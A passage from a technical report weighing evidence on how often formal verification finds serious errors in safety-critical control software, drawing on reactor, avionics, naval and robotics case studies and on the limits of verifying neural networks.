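This sequence is physically plausible, because a pressure close to its limit could easily cross it several times in a few seconds. Pakonen also doesn't list the issue among those that need exact timing or unlikely inputs. It is therefore one of the more convincing examples in the series. Whether the error is serious depends on what flows through the valve and whether an operator would notice that it was open, but Pakonen had to leave out such details to protect the client.

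The fault may also look more obvious here than it did to the designers. Some of the original diagrams behind Pakonen's seven examples had over a hundred blocks, and the blocks that caused the problem were not always close together. In another example, the designers used the same faulty arrangement of blocks in several functions of one system. Pakonen doesn't say whether he counted this as one issue or several.

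### How serious and how likely

By VTT's own assessment, some of the issues could make a periodic test fail or a piece of equipment briefly misbehave. Others could cause a spurious actuation, which could lead to a leak of radioactive material or leave operators with fewer ways to control an accident, and some could cause the loss of a safety function. Issues with these more severe effects clearly meet the definition of a serious error used here. Helminen and Pakonen's *Potential applications of model checking in probabilistic risk assessments* discusses how some of the issues could affect the plant, but the papers that report the totals don't show how many of the 66 are serious.

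In both the 2017 paper and the 2021 journal paper, Pakonen and colleagues warn that they don't consider the safety relevance of the issues, which may be "purely theoretical". VTT often examined one system without the others around it, so a safeguard elsewhere in the plant might make an issue harmless.

The 14 issues that need physically unlikely inputs are the most doubtful, and without them the total is 52. VTT models the control logic but not the reactor, so the checker can make temperatures and pressures change in physically impossible ways. In one published example, a function should start when a measurement falls below 10 and stop when it falls below 8. If the measurement drops from above 10 to below 8 within one processing cycle, the function never starts. A real tank doesn't empty that fast, although a failing sensor might produce such a reading. The analysts looked for more plausible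 input sequences that would cause the 14 issues and found none.

The issues that need exact timing are harder to judge. Suppose a fault occurs only if two events fall within the same 50-millisecond processing cycle, and each event happens at random about once a year. A year has about 630 million such cycles, so the two events would coincide about once in 630 million years. If each happened 100 times a year, they would coincide about once in 63,000 years. Either rate would make the fault almost irrelevant, however bad its consequences.

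But events in a power plant are often not independent. In an example from the 2021 journal paper, the fault occurs if an operator switches on a controller in the same cycle in which the measurements become valid after a restart. The controller then takes zero as its target and wrongly issues a command to close. Pakonen and colleagues describe this as very rare. Still, an operator may well wait for the measurements to appear before switching on the controller, which would make the coincidence much more likely than calculated above. An automatic start-up sequence could make it even more likely.

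A change to a plant is better evidence that an issue mattered than a description of what the issue might cause. Because of VTT's results, Fortum's project at Loviisa modified the reactor trip system, which shuts down the reactor in an emergency, and the power control system, which is not classed as a safety system. The papers don't report how many issues led to these changes or what the faults were. Changing a nuclear control system is slow and expensive because the utility has to approve every change and the regulator has to approve major changes to safety systems. Fortum is therefore unlikely to have made these changes just to tidy the design.

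STUK, the regulator, also values the results because it considers even defects that don't directly affect safety to be evidence of the quality of a supplier's development process. That is a reasonable use of the issues, but it is a reason to report harmless errors too, which makes the total a poorer guide to the number of dangerous ones.

### What a series can show

Single case studies are usually published because they found something interesting, since a company that tries model checking on one system and finds nothing has little reason to write a paper. VTT's totals are less prone to this bias because they count twelve years of jobs, whatever the result of each. The work also covers several suppliers' equipment and both software and fixed circuits, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually poor design. The clients were a regulator and two utilities that needed to know whether the designs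 were sound, rather than researchers looking for a demonstration.

The series still has its own bias, because VTT developed the modelling tool with Fortum, and Pakonen, who wrote or co-wrote all of these papers, argues in them for wider use of the method. He describes the 66 issues as confirmed but doesn't say who confirmed them. VTT reported its findings to the clients, so the plants' engineers probably had a say, but that is weaker evidence than a documented judgement on each issue.

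VTT's clients also asked it to check only selected functions in each plant. At Hanhikivi it concentrated on those that looked more complex, such as functions with memory, delays or feedback loops. The remaining functions may contain fewer errors on average, so we can't estimate the total number of errors in a plant by applying VTT's error rate to the functions it didn't check.

The same gap weakens Pakonen's observation that about two thirds of the faulty designs contained a memory block and about two thirds contained a delay. He suggests that such blocks make a diagram harder to follow, which is plausible, and the valve is a good example. But memory and delays are very common in control logic, so sound designs may contain them just as often. To know whether these blocks are associated with errors, we would need the same figures for the functions in which VTT found none.

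The papers give only rough figures for how much VTT checked. Pakonen mentions hundreds of models and thousands of properties. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, VTT found no more than one issue for every 30 properties, whereas Rockwell Collins found one error for every six in its display manager. This is consistent with VTT checking designs that had mostly passed other checks, while Rockwell Collins checked models at an early stage of development. However, the rates depend on how many properties the analysts chose to write, and VTT's total may include properties it rechecked on later versions of the same design.

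The effort is just as uncertain. In 2017 Pakonen and colleagues estimated that most systems take days rather than weeks, given the right tools. Fortum's engineers add that the requirements have to be well defined. If a typical job takes about a week and VTT finds even one serious error in every few jobs, that is little effort per serious error by the standards of the nuclear industry. But the papers don't report the number of jobs, the number of serious errors, or the time the clients' engineers spent on each finding.

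In recent work at Olkiluoto 1 and 2, VTT also used a different formal method, which looks for forbidden connections between systems that should be independent. It found violations, and the utility, TVO, analysed each one and showed that a failure could not spread through it with unacceptable consequences for the plant. With a similar assessment of the severity of each of the 66 issues, and the number of functions that passed, a reader could calculate how often model checking finds a serious error in a reactor's control logic.

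## Comparisons with testing and review

To calculate the added yield of formal verification, one team has to apply it and another has to apply the project's usual checks to the same system. For a fair comparison, both teams need the same version of the material, and neither should know what the other has found. They should spend equal effort, counting the same kinds of work. Someone who doesn't know which team found which error should grade all the errors on one severity scale.

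The organisers also need to know what each team missed. Comparing the two lists shows which errors only one team found, but not those that both missed. One solution is to plant errors. Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes how Rockwell Collins did this in the 1990s with the AAMP5, an aircraft microprocessor. The company hid two subtle errors in the processor's microcode before sending it to the research institute SRI International, and the proofs exposed both. Two errors are too few to estimate a detection rate, and planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

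None of the comparisons below meets all of these conditions, and none of the software that the teams checked has a learned component.

### A trial on a drone controller

A US Air Force programme called CerTA FCS compared model checking with testing on the flight software of a Lockheed Martin drone, using a separate team for each method. The drone's controller was adaptive, meaning that it changed its behaviour in response to flight conditions, but the teams examined only its redundancy manager, which is ordinary logic. The redundancy manager compares the readings of three copies of each sensor, rejects a sensor that has failed and handles resets.

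Testers from Lockheed Martin and model-checking specialists from Rockwell Collins worked from the same requirements. According to Miller, they communicated only through one Lockheed Martin engineer, to keep either team from influencing the other. *Integration of Formal Analysis into a Model-Based Software Development Process* (Whalen, Cofer and colleagues, 2008) reports that the specialists wrote 62 properties and found 12 errors, ten in the model and two in the requirements. *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems in a Model-Based Development* (Storm, 2009) reports that the testers found no errors, although they accounted for 60% of the two teams' combined effort.

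One of the 12 errors concerned a requirement that a sensor must not be declared failed because it disagreed with the other two for a single frame, which is one cycle of the software. For sensor B, a simplified version of the property is

`G(!b_miscompare => X !b_failed)`

`b_miscompare` is true when the other two readings agree with each other and B's reading is too far from them. `b_failed` is true when the manager reports that B has failed. If B agrees with the others in one frame, it can have disagreed for at most one frame by the next, so the manager must not report B as failed in that next frame.

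The model broke this rule because all three sensors shared one counter of consecutive disagreements. Suppose that the manager rejects a sensor when the count reaches three:

| Frame | Sensor that disagrees | Shared counter | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | A | 2 | Nothing |
| 3 | B | 3 | Declares B failed |

The drone stops using sensor B after one bad reading but keeps using sensor A, which had two. A tester would see this error only by making one sensor fail briefly and then making another fail in the exact frame when the shared count reached its limit. The engineers fixed the error by giving each sensor its own counter.

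### How Lockheed Martin graded the errors

Lockheed Martin classified the 12 errors on a scale in which only severities 1 and 2 affect the safety of flight. Storm also gives the company's estimate of which ones a comprehensive test programme would probably have found:

| Classification | Errors | Would full testing probably have found them? |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2 | 0 | – |
| Severity 3 | 4 | One of the four |
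| Severity 4 | 2 | Both |
| Led to a change in the requirements | 2 | No estimate |
| Redundant | 1 | – |
| Concerned a requirement that the demonstration software didn't implement | 3 | – |

The last two rows contain four findings that are hard to count as separate software errors, which leaves eight. Six of these have a severity grade, and none of the six is serious in the sense used here. The other two, both requirement errors, have no grade. One or both could have been serious, but nothing in the published accounts suggests it. The trial therefore shows that model checking can find design errors that testers miss, but not that it finds dangerous ones.

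According to the estimate in the last column, full testing would probably have found three of the six graded errors. For these errors, a fairer comparison is therefore six found by model checking and three by testing, rather than 12 and none. The other three, all of severity 3, are the best available figure for what model checking added. That figure is still an opinion, because nobody ran the full test programme, which might also have found errors that model checking missed.

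### Whether the teams were looking for the same things

Storm's main explanation for the testers' result is that the demonstration "was not a comprehensive test program". He adds that many of the errors were of kinds that can't feasibly be tested for in the whole system, such as intermittent failures, nearly simultaneous failures and particular sequences of failures. The specialists instead split the redundancy manager into three small parts and checked each separately. Checking all 62 properties took about seven minutes.

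The specialists also began without any assumptions about the environment. When a counterexample depended on inputs that the requirements ruled out, Whalen and colleagues preferred to change the model to handle those inputs if they could. They note that a tester, who knows how aircraft behave, is unlikely to try a case in which the plane is "flying upside-down and backwards". Some of the 12 errors may therefore be weaknesses that appear only with abnormal inputs. Finding these is useful, but a tester who missed them because they never tried such inputs did not necessarily do a poor job.

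Because the testers found no errors, the capture-recapture formula also can't be used to estimate how many errors both teams missed. It would multiply the two teams' counts, 12 and zero, and divide by the number of errors both teams found, which is zero, so the result is undefined.

### Which hours count

The 40% to 60% split counts different work for each team. The specialists' hours include diagnosing the errors, correcting the model and checking it again. The testers' hours cover only writing, running and repairing the tests, because they had no errors to correct. If the comparison had left out work done after an error was found, model checking would have taken an even smaller share of the hours.

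However, the split leaves out the time spent preparing the tools. Whalen and colleagues put the total formal effort at 399.8 hours, but only about 130 of those were for work they would have to repeat for each new application. They spent the rest extending Rockwell Collins's software to read Lockheed Martin's models. If the 40% formal share covers only the 130 hours, testing took about 195 hours, and including the tool work would raise the formal share to about 67%. That figure would be unfair to formal verification, because Lockheed Martin also improved its test equipment during the programme, and Storm doesn't give the hours for this.

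Counting only the 130 hours, model checking took about 11 hours for each of the 12 reported errors, and about 43 hours for each of the three that full testing would probably have missed. No serious errors were confirmed, so the hours per serious error can't be calculated.

Later work on the same software took much less time. Lockheed Martin supplied a modified version of the part that compares the sensors, with ten new requirements. The specialists adapted the model, checked it and analysed the results in about eight hours. Six of the new properties failed, all because of one logic error.

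Published accounts of the trial disagree about how much time the testers spent. In their 2010 article on the display manager and this trial, Miller and colleagues write that the testers spent "almost half as much" time as the specialists, which would mean that the testers had less time. Miller's own paper has "almost half again as much", which fits the 60% and 40%, so the article probably contains a slip.

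### Results without a testing team

The second phase of CerTA tried model checking on software with much more arithmetic. The effector blender of a similar drone calculates commands for six control surfaces from a large set of decimal numbers. The specialists checked whether each command would always stay within limits that the software recalculated as it ran. To make this possible, they converted the numbers to a less precise form, so a successful check no longer proved the original design correct. They could still confirm an apparent error by simulating the original model.

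In the second phase, the specialists found and corrected five previously unknown errors, as well as several potential errors that defensive programming had been hiding. Miller gives no severity grades for these errors, and no testing team worked alongside the specialists. The second phase therefore adds evidence about what model checking can handle, but not about how it compares with testing.

Asking the engineers what their usual checks would have missed costs less than using a second team. Rockwell Collins did this with the FCS 5000, a flight control system for business and regional jets. Formal verification of an early version of its mode logic revealed 26 errors, 17 of which were found by the model checker. The engineers judged that testing and inspection might have missed 13 of those 17, but they considered only one likely to be missed.

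A company could truthfully report either that its usual checks might have missed 14 of 17 errors or that they would probably have missed one. The larger number is a weak measure of what formal verification adds, because a tester might miss almost any error. The smaller number is closer to how many extra errors verification found, though both numbers are opinions.

### Proof and testing on a naval system

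In *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, King, Hammond and colleagues followed a whole project instead of one trial. The project developed SHOLIS, a system that warns crews on British naval ships when sensor readings exceed the safe limits for helicopter operations, such as landing. Praxis Critical Systems wrote the specification partly in Z, a formal language based on set theory, and the code in SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada that comes with tools for proof.

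The project took 19 person-years, and the team recorded the stage at which it found each fault. It counted only faults that could have led to a fault in the delivered system, so it left out mistakes in test scripts and simple errors in documents. A seminar slide, *Fault Breakdown*, lists the shares of faults and effort by stage. The last column divides the first share by the second:

| Stage | Share of faults | Share of effort | Faults ÷ effort |
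|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| Unit testing | 15.75% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Integration testing | 1.25% | 1% | 1.3 |
| Proof of the code | 5.25% | 4.5% | 1.2 |
| System validation testing | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Acceptance testing | 1.25% | 1.5% | 0.8 |

Proving properties of the specification revealed about as many faults as unit testing, for a tenth of the effort. Stages such as design, coding and management account for the remaining faults and effort. King and colleagues report 50 specification faults from the proof stage. The proofs took 2.5% of the 19 person-years, or a little under six person-months, so each fault took roughly two working days to find.

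Two teams, the developers and an independent group, had already formally reviewed the specification and missed all 50 faults. Later work might still have revealed some of them, because the independent group was going through the same specification at the time to write roughly 300 pages of system tests.

Most of the proofs concerned preconditions, which define the situations in which an operation can go ahead. King and colleagues sort the main faults that these proofs revealed into five types:

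| Type of fault | Number |
|---|---|
| Contradictory instructions for the same situation | 11 |
| A missing case | 7 |
| The wrong behaviour, precisely described | 6 |
| Missing information about what the user had already done | 4 |
| A value left open by mistake | 4 |

The engineers noticed the six cases of wrong behaviour and the four open values because they had to understand the text thoroughly before they could prove anything about it. The proofs didn't directly expose these problems. As in the NASA studies, the findings came partly from careful reading, though the formal work gave the engineers a reason to read that carefully.

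### How far the SHOLIS figures can be trusted

The stages on SHOLIS were aimed at different faults. Proofs about the specification, like other formal checks, are poor at revealing that it describes the wrong system. System validation testing often revealed this by exposing faults in the requirements or in their translation into Z. A project that cut these tests to make room for more proof could miss faults that only the tests would find.

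The order of the stages also affects the comparison. The proofs of the specification came early, when there were more faults left to find. Most of the proofs of the code began after much of the unit testing was complete, when fewer faults remained, but they still found faults at almost twice the rate of unit testing.

King and colleagues had not yet been able to analyse the severity of the faults properly, but their examples suggest that accounting for it could change the ranking. Most of the faults found by the code proofs were run-time errors, such as a number growing too large, that could occur only in very unlikely circumstances. But one was significant. The proof revealed a way to reach a state that should have been impossible, and a developer then reached it by pressing a few buttons on the test installation. Unit and integration testing found several faults that could have appeared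 in realistic use, including some in two critical calculations where the proof tools couldn't reason precisely about rounding.

The effort counted for the proofs excludes writing the specification, because Praxis would have written it in Z anyway. For a company that wouldn't, the extra writing should count as part of the effort. If we add the whole specification stage, with its 3.25% of the faults and 5% of the effort, the ratio falls from 6.4 to about 2.6, which is only slightly better than system validation testing. This adjustment is harsh, since any project has to write some kind of specification.

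King and colleagues describe SHOLIS as a commercial development, "not a scientific experiment". Three of the four worked for Praxis, which owned the SPARK tools, so they had an interest in the result. The project is also old, and Ladkin (2016), in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, warns that formal techniques have improved since then. Test automation has improved too, so it is unclear whether the ratios would be higher or lower today.

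### Differences between people and between parts

Researchers can also compare methods within one system if engineers developed its parts differently. Pfleeger and Hatton compared the failure rates of the formally and informally specified parts of CDIS, an information system for air traffic control. They could not credit formal methods alone for the system's reliability. The parts of a system differ in difficulty, and a company has good reasons for choosing which ones to specify formally. If those parts fail less often, they may have been easier to get right, or had better programmers or more thorough tests.

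Formal specification can also improve software without a formal check. King and colleagues cite the analysis of CDIS as evidence that formal specification leads to simpler code that is easier to understand. Simpler code is probably easier to test too, so the specification may indirectly help testers find some errors. A count of errors by stage would attribute these errors to testing alone.

Experiments with students can avoid some of these problems because everyone can work on the same task. Sobel and Clarkson compared students who used formal methods with students who didn't, and concluded that formal methods led to better programs. Berry and Tichy replied that the groups might have differed in skill and motivation. If able or enthusiastic students are more likely to study formal methods, they may write better programs whether or not they use what they learned. Extra teaching and attention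 could also improve their programs. To rule out these explanations, a researcher would need to assign students to groups at random and give both groups equally demanding training.

The industrial comparisons have the same weakness. The model-checking team in the CerTA trial came from the company that had built the tools. All four engineers who did the SHOLIS proofs were experienced mathematicians and software engineers who had used formal methods for years. A company that buys the same tools for its existing staff may get less from them, at least at first.

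### Who calculates the savings

Claims that formal verification saves money usually depend on how much more an error costs when engineers find it late. Storm says a defect found in testing costs 15 times as much to fix as one found in design, but he doesn't explain in his slides where the figure comes from. The Bosch repair times imply a smaller ratio, with errors found in vehicle tests taking about five to eight times as long to fix as those found in the earlier reviews. Neither ratio shows how many of the errors found late would have been caught earlier by a formal check.

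Storm's estimate of the cost of testing itself is easier to check. He adds up the cost of the simulators, flight hardware, building, electricity and staff, and gets $1,258.55 per hour of integrated system testing. The test engineer accounts for only $200 of this, so a comparison in person-hours, like the one in the CerTA trial, can understate the cost of testing. But we can't multiply the testers' 195 hours by the full hourly rate, because they spent some of that time writing test cases away from the equipment.

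The US Federal Aviation Administration commissioned a review of such claims. *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016) describes "significant cost savings" at Rockwell Collins. It explains that the company used formal verification to correct its requirements and models early, so the resulting code passed its tests with few faults and needed little rework. This explanation is plausible, but the review doesn't measure the savings independently. It gives no sum of money, includes no similar project without formal verification for comparison, and relies on the company's own publications. Heimdahl had also co-written the flight guidance study with Rockwell Collins's engineers.

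Heimdahl and colleagues are more sceptical of Esterel Technologies, which claimed that customers of its modelling tool, SCADE, could save 60% of development costs: 20% by generating code automatically, 30% by no longer testing each unit and 10% by using formal verification to reduce later tests. The reviewers think coding is closer to 5% of the cost than 20%. They add that engineers who don't test the generated code have to test the model instead, so most of the 30% is not a saving. They found the last 10% more promising, but Esterel had only estimated it.

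Airbus and Dassault Aviation used proofs of code to replace some unit tests, and engineers from both companies reported large savings. The savings came when the software changed, because repeating a proof took less work than revising a large set of tests. There were no savings the first time the companies verified a piece of software, because writing the formal requirements and assumptions took too much work. If software rarely changes, later savings might never make up for that initial work.

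Verification also tends to take less time as a team gains experience, but the figures can make the drop look larger than it is. Miller reports that verification took 308 hours per instruction on the AAMP5 and only about 38 on a later processor, the AAMP-FV. The first figure is the whole project's hours divided by the 11 instructions that the team proved correct, but some of those hours went into a specification covering 108 instructions. The proofs took about 800 hours, or 73 per instruction. The later processor was also simpler, and its designers had intended it to be verifiable. Experience probably reduced the time needed, but by less than a factor of eight.

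A financial comparison can also leave out errors that engineers notice by accident. An experienced engineer who writes a test may realise that the requirement itself is wrong, even if the test passes. Heimdahl and colleagues call this "collateral validation" and warn that a project may lose it when tools replace manual work. In the flight guidance study, engineers had implemented the heading switch correctly although its written requirement was incomplete. If a tool had generated the code from that requirement, nobody would have added the missing conditions.

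## Pilots on autonomous and AI-based systems

None of the comparisons with testing covered a learned component. The studies of autonomous systems and neural networks below mostly examined what engineers can specify and prove, so they provide more evidence about where formal methods work than about how many errors those methods find. A robot's route-planning logic is only a little harder to specify than an aircraft's mode logic, but nobody has a complete formal requirement for recognising a pedestrian.

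### An inspection rover

Bourbouh and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, designed a rover that explores an indoor area and drives to any place hotter than expected, avoiding obstacles and recharging when necessary. The rover doesn't come from a real mission. It chooses its own goals and routes, but the parts the team verified are ordinary logic with no learned component.

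The team started from hazards instead of an existing list of requirements, and identified 25 of them. The two top-level hazards were losing the rover and ending the inspection before visiting every hot spot. The team rated the loss of the rover as catastrophic, but that rating doesn't show how serious any errors it found later were.

Starting from hazards partly addresses the problem of missing requirements, which consistency checks can't solve. It also led the team to improve the design by adding a component that checks the rover's map, for example to make sure that an obstacle and the charging station aren't in the same place. The team reports making this change before formalising the requirements, so it shouldn't be counted among the errors found by formal verification.

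The team wrote 28 requirements in FRET, three of them for the rover as a whole:

| The rover shall… | Result |
|---|---|
| not run out of battery | Proved in under 20 seconds |
| visit all reachable hot spots | Proved in minutes on a map of 3 × 3 squares and in hours on one of 4 × 4. The checker ran out of time on larger maps |
| not collide with an obstacle | Not verified |

To check these, the team assumed that each component met its own requirements and used the model checker to try to prove that the whole rover then met the overall requirement. This divides a large problem into smaller ones, but it needs a model of every component involved. Collision avoidance depends on the vision component, for which the team had no model.

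The team did prove something narrower. It modelled the route planner in Event-B, a method based on theorem proving, and proved that no route passes through a known obstacle:

`for every plan p and every location x in p: x is not in Obs`

`Obs` is the set of obstacle locations that the planner receives. If the vision component misses a chair, the chair isn't in `Obs`, and a route straight through it satisfies the formula. The pilot therefore covered collision avoidance but not vision, the component most likely to use a neural network in a real rover.

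The battery result depends on an assumption too. The rover turns on a recharge flag when it doesn't have enough charge to reach its goal and get from there to the charging station:

`recharge = charge < cost(route to goal) + cost(goal to charger)`

If the wheels slip and each move uses more charge than the model assumes, the rover can run out of battery even though the proof is correct. The team therefore made the rover abandon the inspection and return to the charger when the model's assumptions about consumption fail. That works only if the rover detects this while it still has enough charge to get back.

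One of the component requirements has the same ambiguity as the roll-hold requirement on the Lockheed Martin autopilot. In English, the rover must select the charging station "whenever the recharge flag is set to true". The formula that FRET produced is

`H((recharge & (Y(!recharge) | FTP)) => (goal = chargePosition))`

`FTP` is true only at the first step of the run, so the formula applies only at the step when the flag turns on. A rover that selects the charger at that step and a hot spot at the next, while the flag is still on, satisfies the formula. Bourbouh and colleagues explain this, and their own design keeps the charger as the goal for as long as the flag is on. But a rover with a different design could pass the same check and still run out of power.

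The pilot is not much use for estimating yield. The same team invented the rover, wrote the requirements and built the models, so most of the mistakes they found would have been their own, and they could correct them along the way. Farrell and colleagues give no error count for the rover in their 2025 overview of this and other FRET projects. The pilot also shows that a requirement can be easy to formalise but impossible to verify with these tools. The team expressed all 28 requirements in FRET's language, though seven needed extra variables because they concerned every location on the map. One of the 28 was that the rover must correctly recognise its own position, which the team concluded needs a physical test.

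### A robotic arm for space debris

In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) checked almost finished software that lets a robotic arm grip the engine nozzle of a satellite or spent rocket stage. A sensor produces a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions. The software removes the background, thins out the remaining points, divides the nozzle's surface into smooth patches, works out a possible grip for each patch and selects the best one. It uses geometry and statistics, with no trained neural network.

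The developers had not formalised detailed requirements, so the analysts worked out 20 with them. The analysts then rewrote the main steps of the software in Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what must be true before and after each piece of code and a prover checks these statements. Dafny lacked the library functions that the original Python program used, so they wrote simplified versions. The prover verified everything automatically once the analysts had dealt with two problems.

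One was a missing requirement. The software thins out the point cloud by dividing space into small cubes, and the proof holds only if the cube size is greater than zero, which none of the 20 requirements stated. How serious this gap is depends on where the cube size comes from. If a programmer has hard-coded a positive value, the gap is harmless, but if an operator can enter the value, they might enter zero.

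The other problem was in the step that removes the background by discarding every point beyond a certain distance. If all the points are beyond that distance, none are left, which violates a requirement that later steps receive at least one point. The analysts changed the model so that the step returns a copy of the original cloud in this case.

With this change the requirement holds, but the arm may not be safer. If every point is beyond the limit, the sensor is probably detecting only background, and the step now passes all those points on as if they were the nozzle. Later steps might then find a grip on the background. Under another requirement, the software must report when it has found no valid grip, which may be the better response here. The proof can't show which response is better, because the analysts used the prover to check only whether the output was non-empty, no larger than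 the input, and identical to the input if the two were the same size.

The choice of grip has a similar gap. The analysts proved that one part of the program picks the grip with the best score, but if no grip reaches the ideal score, the program as a whole returns the first one on its list. For the whole program, they proved only that the chosen grip is one of those it calculated.

The verification competition VerifyThis 2022 later used the thinning step as a problem. Farrell and colleagues report that the organisers set five tasks, from showing that the code uses memory safely to showing that it thins the cloud correctly. Three teams shared the best score, two out of five. No team proved that the thinned cloud was correct, or even that it stayed within the bounds of the original. The thinning step is a few lines of conventional image processing, so robot software can be hard to verify even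 without neural networks.

### What the monitors could catch

Since the Dafny proofs covered a simplified model, the researchers also monitored the real software as it ran. They used a tool that intercepts the messages between a robot's components and checks them against formal properties, both in simulation and on a physical test bed with an arm and a mock-up of the debris. According to Farrell and colleagues, the monitors "identified bugs in the requirements", which the researchers then corrected. The overview doesn't say how many bugs there were or how serious they were.

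The overview mentions errors in the requirements but not in the robot. When a monitor raises an alarm while the robot is visibly doing what its designers want, the most likely explanation is that the formula is wrong. Monitoring can therefore find a requirement that is wrong but consistent with all the others, which a check of the requirements alone would miss. But it needs a working system, so it finds these errors late.

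One of the monitored requirements was that the spacecraft must never be in the same position as its target:

`G !(position(SV) = position(TGT))`

`SV` is the spacecraft and `TGT` the target. If "position" means a single point, such as the centre of each object, the two could collide while their centres were still two metres apart, without triggering the monitor. A minimum distance would be safer, but the arm has to touch the target, so someone would have to decide how close the spacecraft may come and which parts may make contact. It is unclear from the overview whether this requirement was among those the researchers corrected.

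Timing also limits what a monitor can report. Of the 20 requirements, 17 have no deadline, and FRET interprets a missing deadline as "eventually". Suppose that the arm must eventually grasp the target:

`F grasped`

Even if the arm has done nothing for an hour, it could still grasp the target in the next second, so no finite recording violates the formula. To get an alarm, an analyst has to add a deadline or treat the end of the test as one. The researchers built their monitors by hand, so they could make such choices. A shorter deadline would produce more violations from the same robot, so the number of violations is a poor measure of the number of errors.

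### How far neural-network verification has come

For learned components, the verification methods themselves are a bottleneck. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) credits DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme with advancing them, but concludes that they are still "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models. It bases this partly on a 2023 international competition for verification tools, whose leading approach had been tested on small image collections such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Both the tools and the perception models they would have to verify have probably improved since then.

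The difficulty comes from the way these networks calculate. In a common design, each artificial neuron adds up its inputs to get a number x and outputs

`y = max(0, x)`

A ReLU neuron outputs its input x if x is positive and zero otherwise, and a checker can handle either case easily. When it can't determine whether x is positive for all the inputs in question, it has to consider both cases separately. Twenty such splits can produce about a million cases, and forty can produce over a trillion. Good tools rule out most cases without examining them, but the National Academies warn that even some small networks still can't be verified.

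Most of this work concerns robustness to small pixel changes, which is only a partial safety requirement because a network can meet it and still be consistently wrong. The National Academies consider this robustness useful against attackers who deliberately alter an image, but argue that changes in real conditions, such as the weather, matter more in most applications.

Robustness failures are also hard to count. Suppose a tool checks a network on 1,000 images and finds that a small change to the image alters the network's answer on 50 of them. Engineers can't correct the 50 answers one by one, as they could correct 50 faulty lines of code. They have to retrain the network, which might remove all 50 failures at once and introduce others. In ordinary software, the safest way to count errors is to count corrections, but here all 50 failures may lead to a single correction, which may not improve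 the network overall.

The severity of these failures is just as uncertain. A counterexample is an image altered by the worst possible combination of tiny changes. An attacker could produce it on purpose, but ordinary camera noise is very unlikely to. Like the 14 Finnish reactor issues that needed physically unlikely inputs, many robustness failures are therefore real in the model but may not occur in service.

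The National Academies suggest a more realistic alternative, in which a second network first learns what a change such as bad weather does to an image. If `fog(x, t)` is the image x with fog of thickness t, a requirement could be

`for every t from 0 to T: label(fog(x, t)) = label(x)`

Someone has to choose T, because in thick enough fog a pedestrian is invisible and no network could label the image correctly. The proof also covers only fog as the second network generates it. If that network never learned how headlights glare in fog, the verification won't find failures caused by glare.

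Language models are even harder to verify. The National Academies state that it isn't feasible to scale existing methods to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. At present, formal verification could find errors only in the software around these models.

### "Always detect pedestrians"

Even a perfect tool would need a requirement to check. Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, use the example "Always detect pedestrians" to illustrate the gap between what people want and what a network processes. The requirement is easy to write as a formula:

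`G(pedestrian_present => pedestrian_reported)`

A tool can read the right-hand side directly because it is an output of the network. The left-hand side is a fact about the street, so without a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, a checker would need another instrument that detects pedestrians more reliably than the network does. In practice, people mark the pedestrians in a collection of images, so engineers know only for those images whether the left-hand side is true.

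The labelled images thus take the place of a definition. According to the National Academies, training data specify a machine-learning component. Engineers therefore need requirements for the data, and the first research gap the National Academies list is the need for better tools to write such requirements and collect data that meet them.

A formal check could help here. Suppose engineers decide that their images should cover 5 kinds of weather, 4 times of day, 3 distances and 6 postures. A simple program can list which of the 360 combinations have no images. Like a search for missing cases in a table of requirements, this check covers only the categories that people thought to include. If nobody thought of wheelchair users, the program won't report that images of them are missing. The National Academies recommend starting from a description of where the system will operate and also analysing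 the collected data for unexpected kinds of variation, which should catch some of these omissions.

A network trained on complete data can still learn the wrong feature. If most pedestrians in the images are on zebra crossings, the network may learn to recognise the crossing instead of the pedestrian. It will do well on any test set with the same pattern but fail when somebody crosses elsewhere. Engineers who anticipate this can add images that break the pattern, but a requirement that specifies only the number of pedestrians would be met with or without these images.

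The National Academies also propose a kind of requirement that includes severity from the start. The engineers divide the task into scenarios and estimate the harm that could result in each. The network must then keep the total risk below a limit, for a whole range of assumptions about how often each scenario occurs. In simplified form, with p for the probability of a scenario, m for the probability that the network misses a pedestrian in it, and h for the harm:

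`p1·m1·h1 + p2·m2·h2 + … ≤ limit, for every permitted set of p`

In an invented example, a network misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 1% at night, each miss has a harm of 1, and the risk limit is 0.004. If 20% of encounters are at night, the risk is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0028, and the network passes. If half are at night, the risk is 0.0055, and it fails. So whether the network meets the requirement depends on whether the permitted range includes a taxi that works mostly at night.

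This is closer than robustness to what a safety engineer wants, and it would make results easier to compare across projects. But engineers would have to estimate m from samples, since there is nothing for a model checker to search, and the result would be a failure rate instead of a number of errors.

Another approach gives the ordinary software a requirement that a tool can check, and leaves the uncertainty to statistics. Instead of one label, a network can return a set of labels that contains the right one with a stated probability, such as 99%. The car can then have the rule

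`G((pedestrian in labels) => slow_down)`

A model checker can verify that the control software follows this rule. The 99% comes from a separate statistical calculation, which the National Academies say must match the conditions after deployment. A car calibrated in summer may not reach 99% in snow. Even if the average is 99%, the figure could be much lower for children or for people in dark clothing.

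Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu propose using a second AI model as the missing instrument. Their example is an experimental NASA rover that must keep moving along a path until it reaches a traffic cone, which is roughly

`G(on_path => F cone_encounter)`

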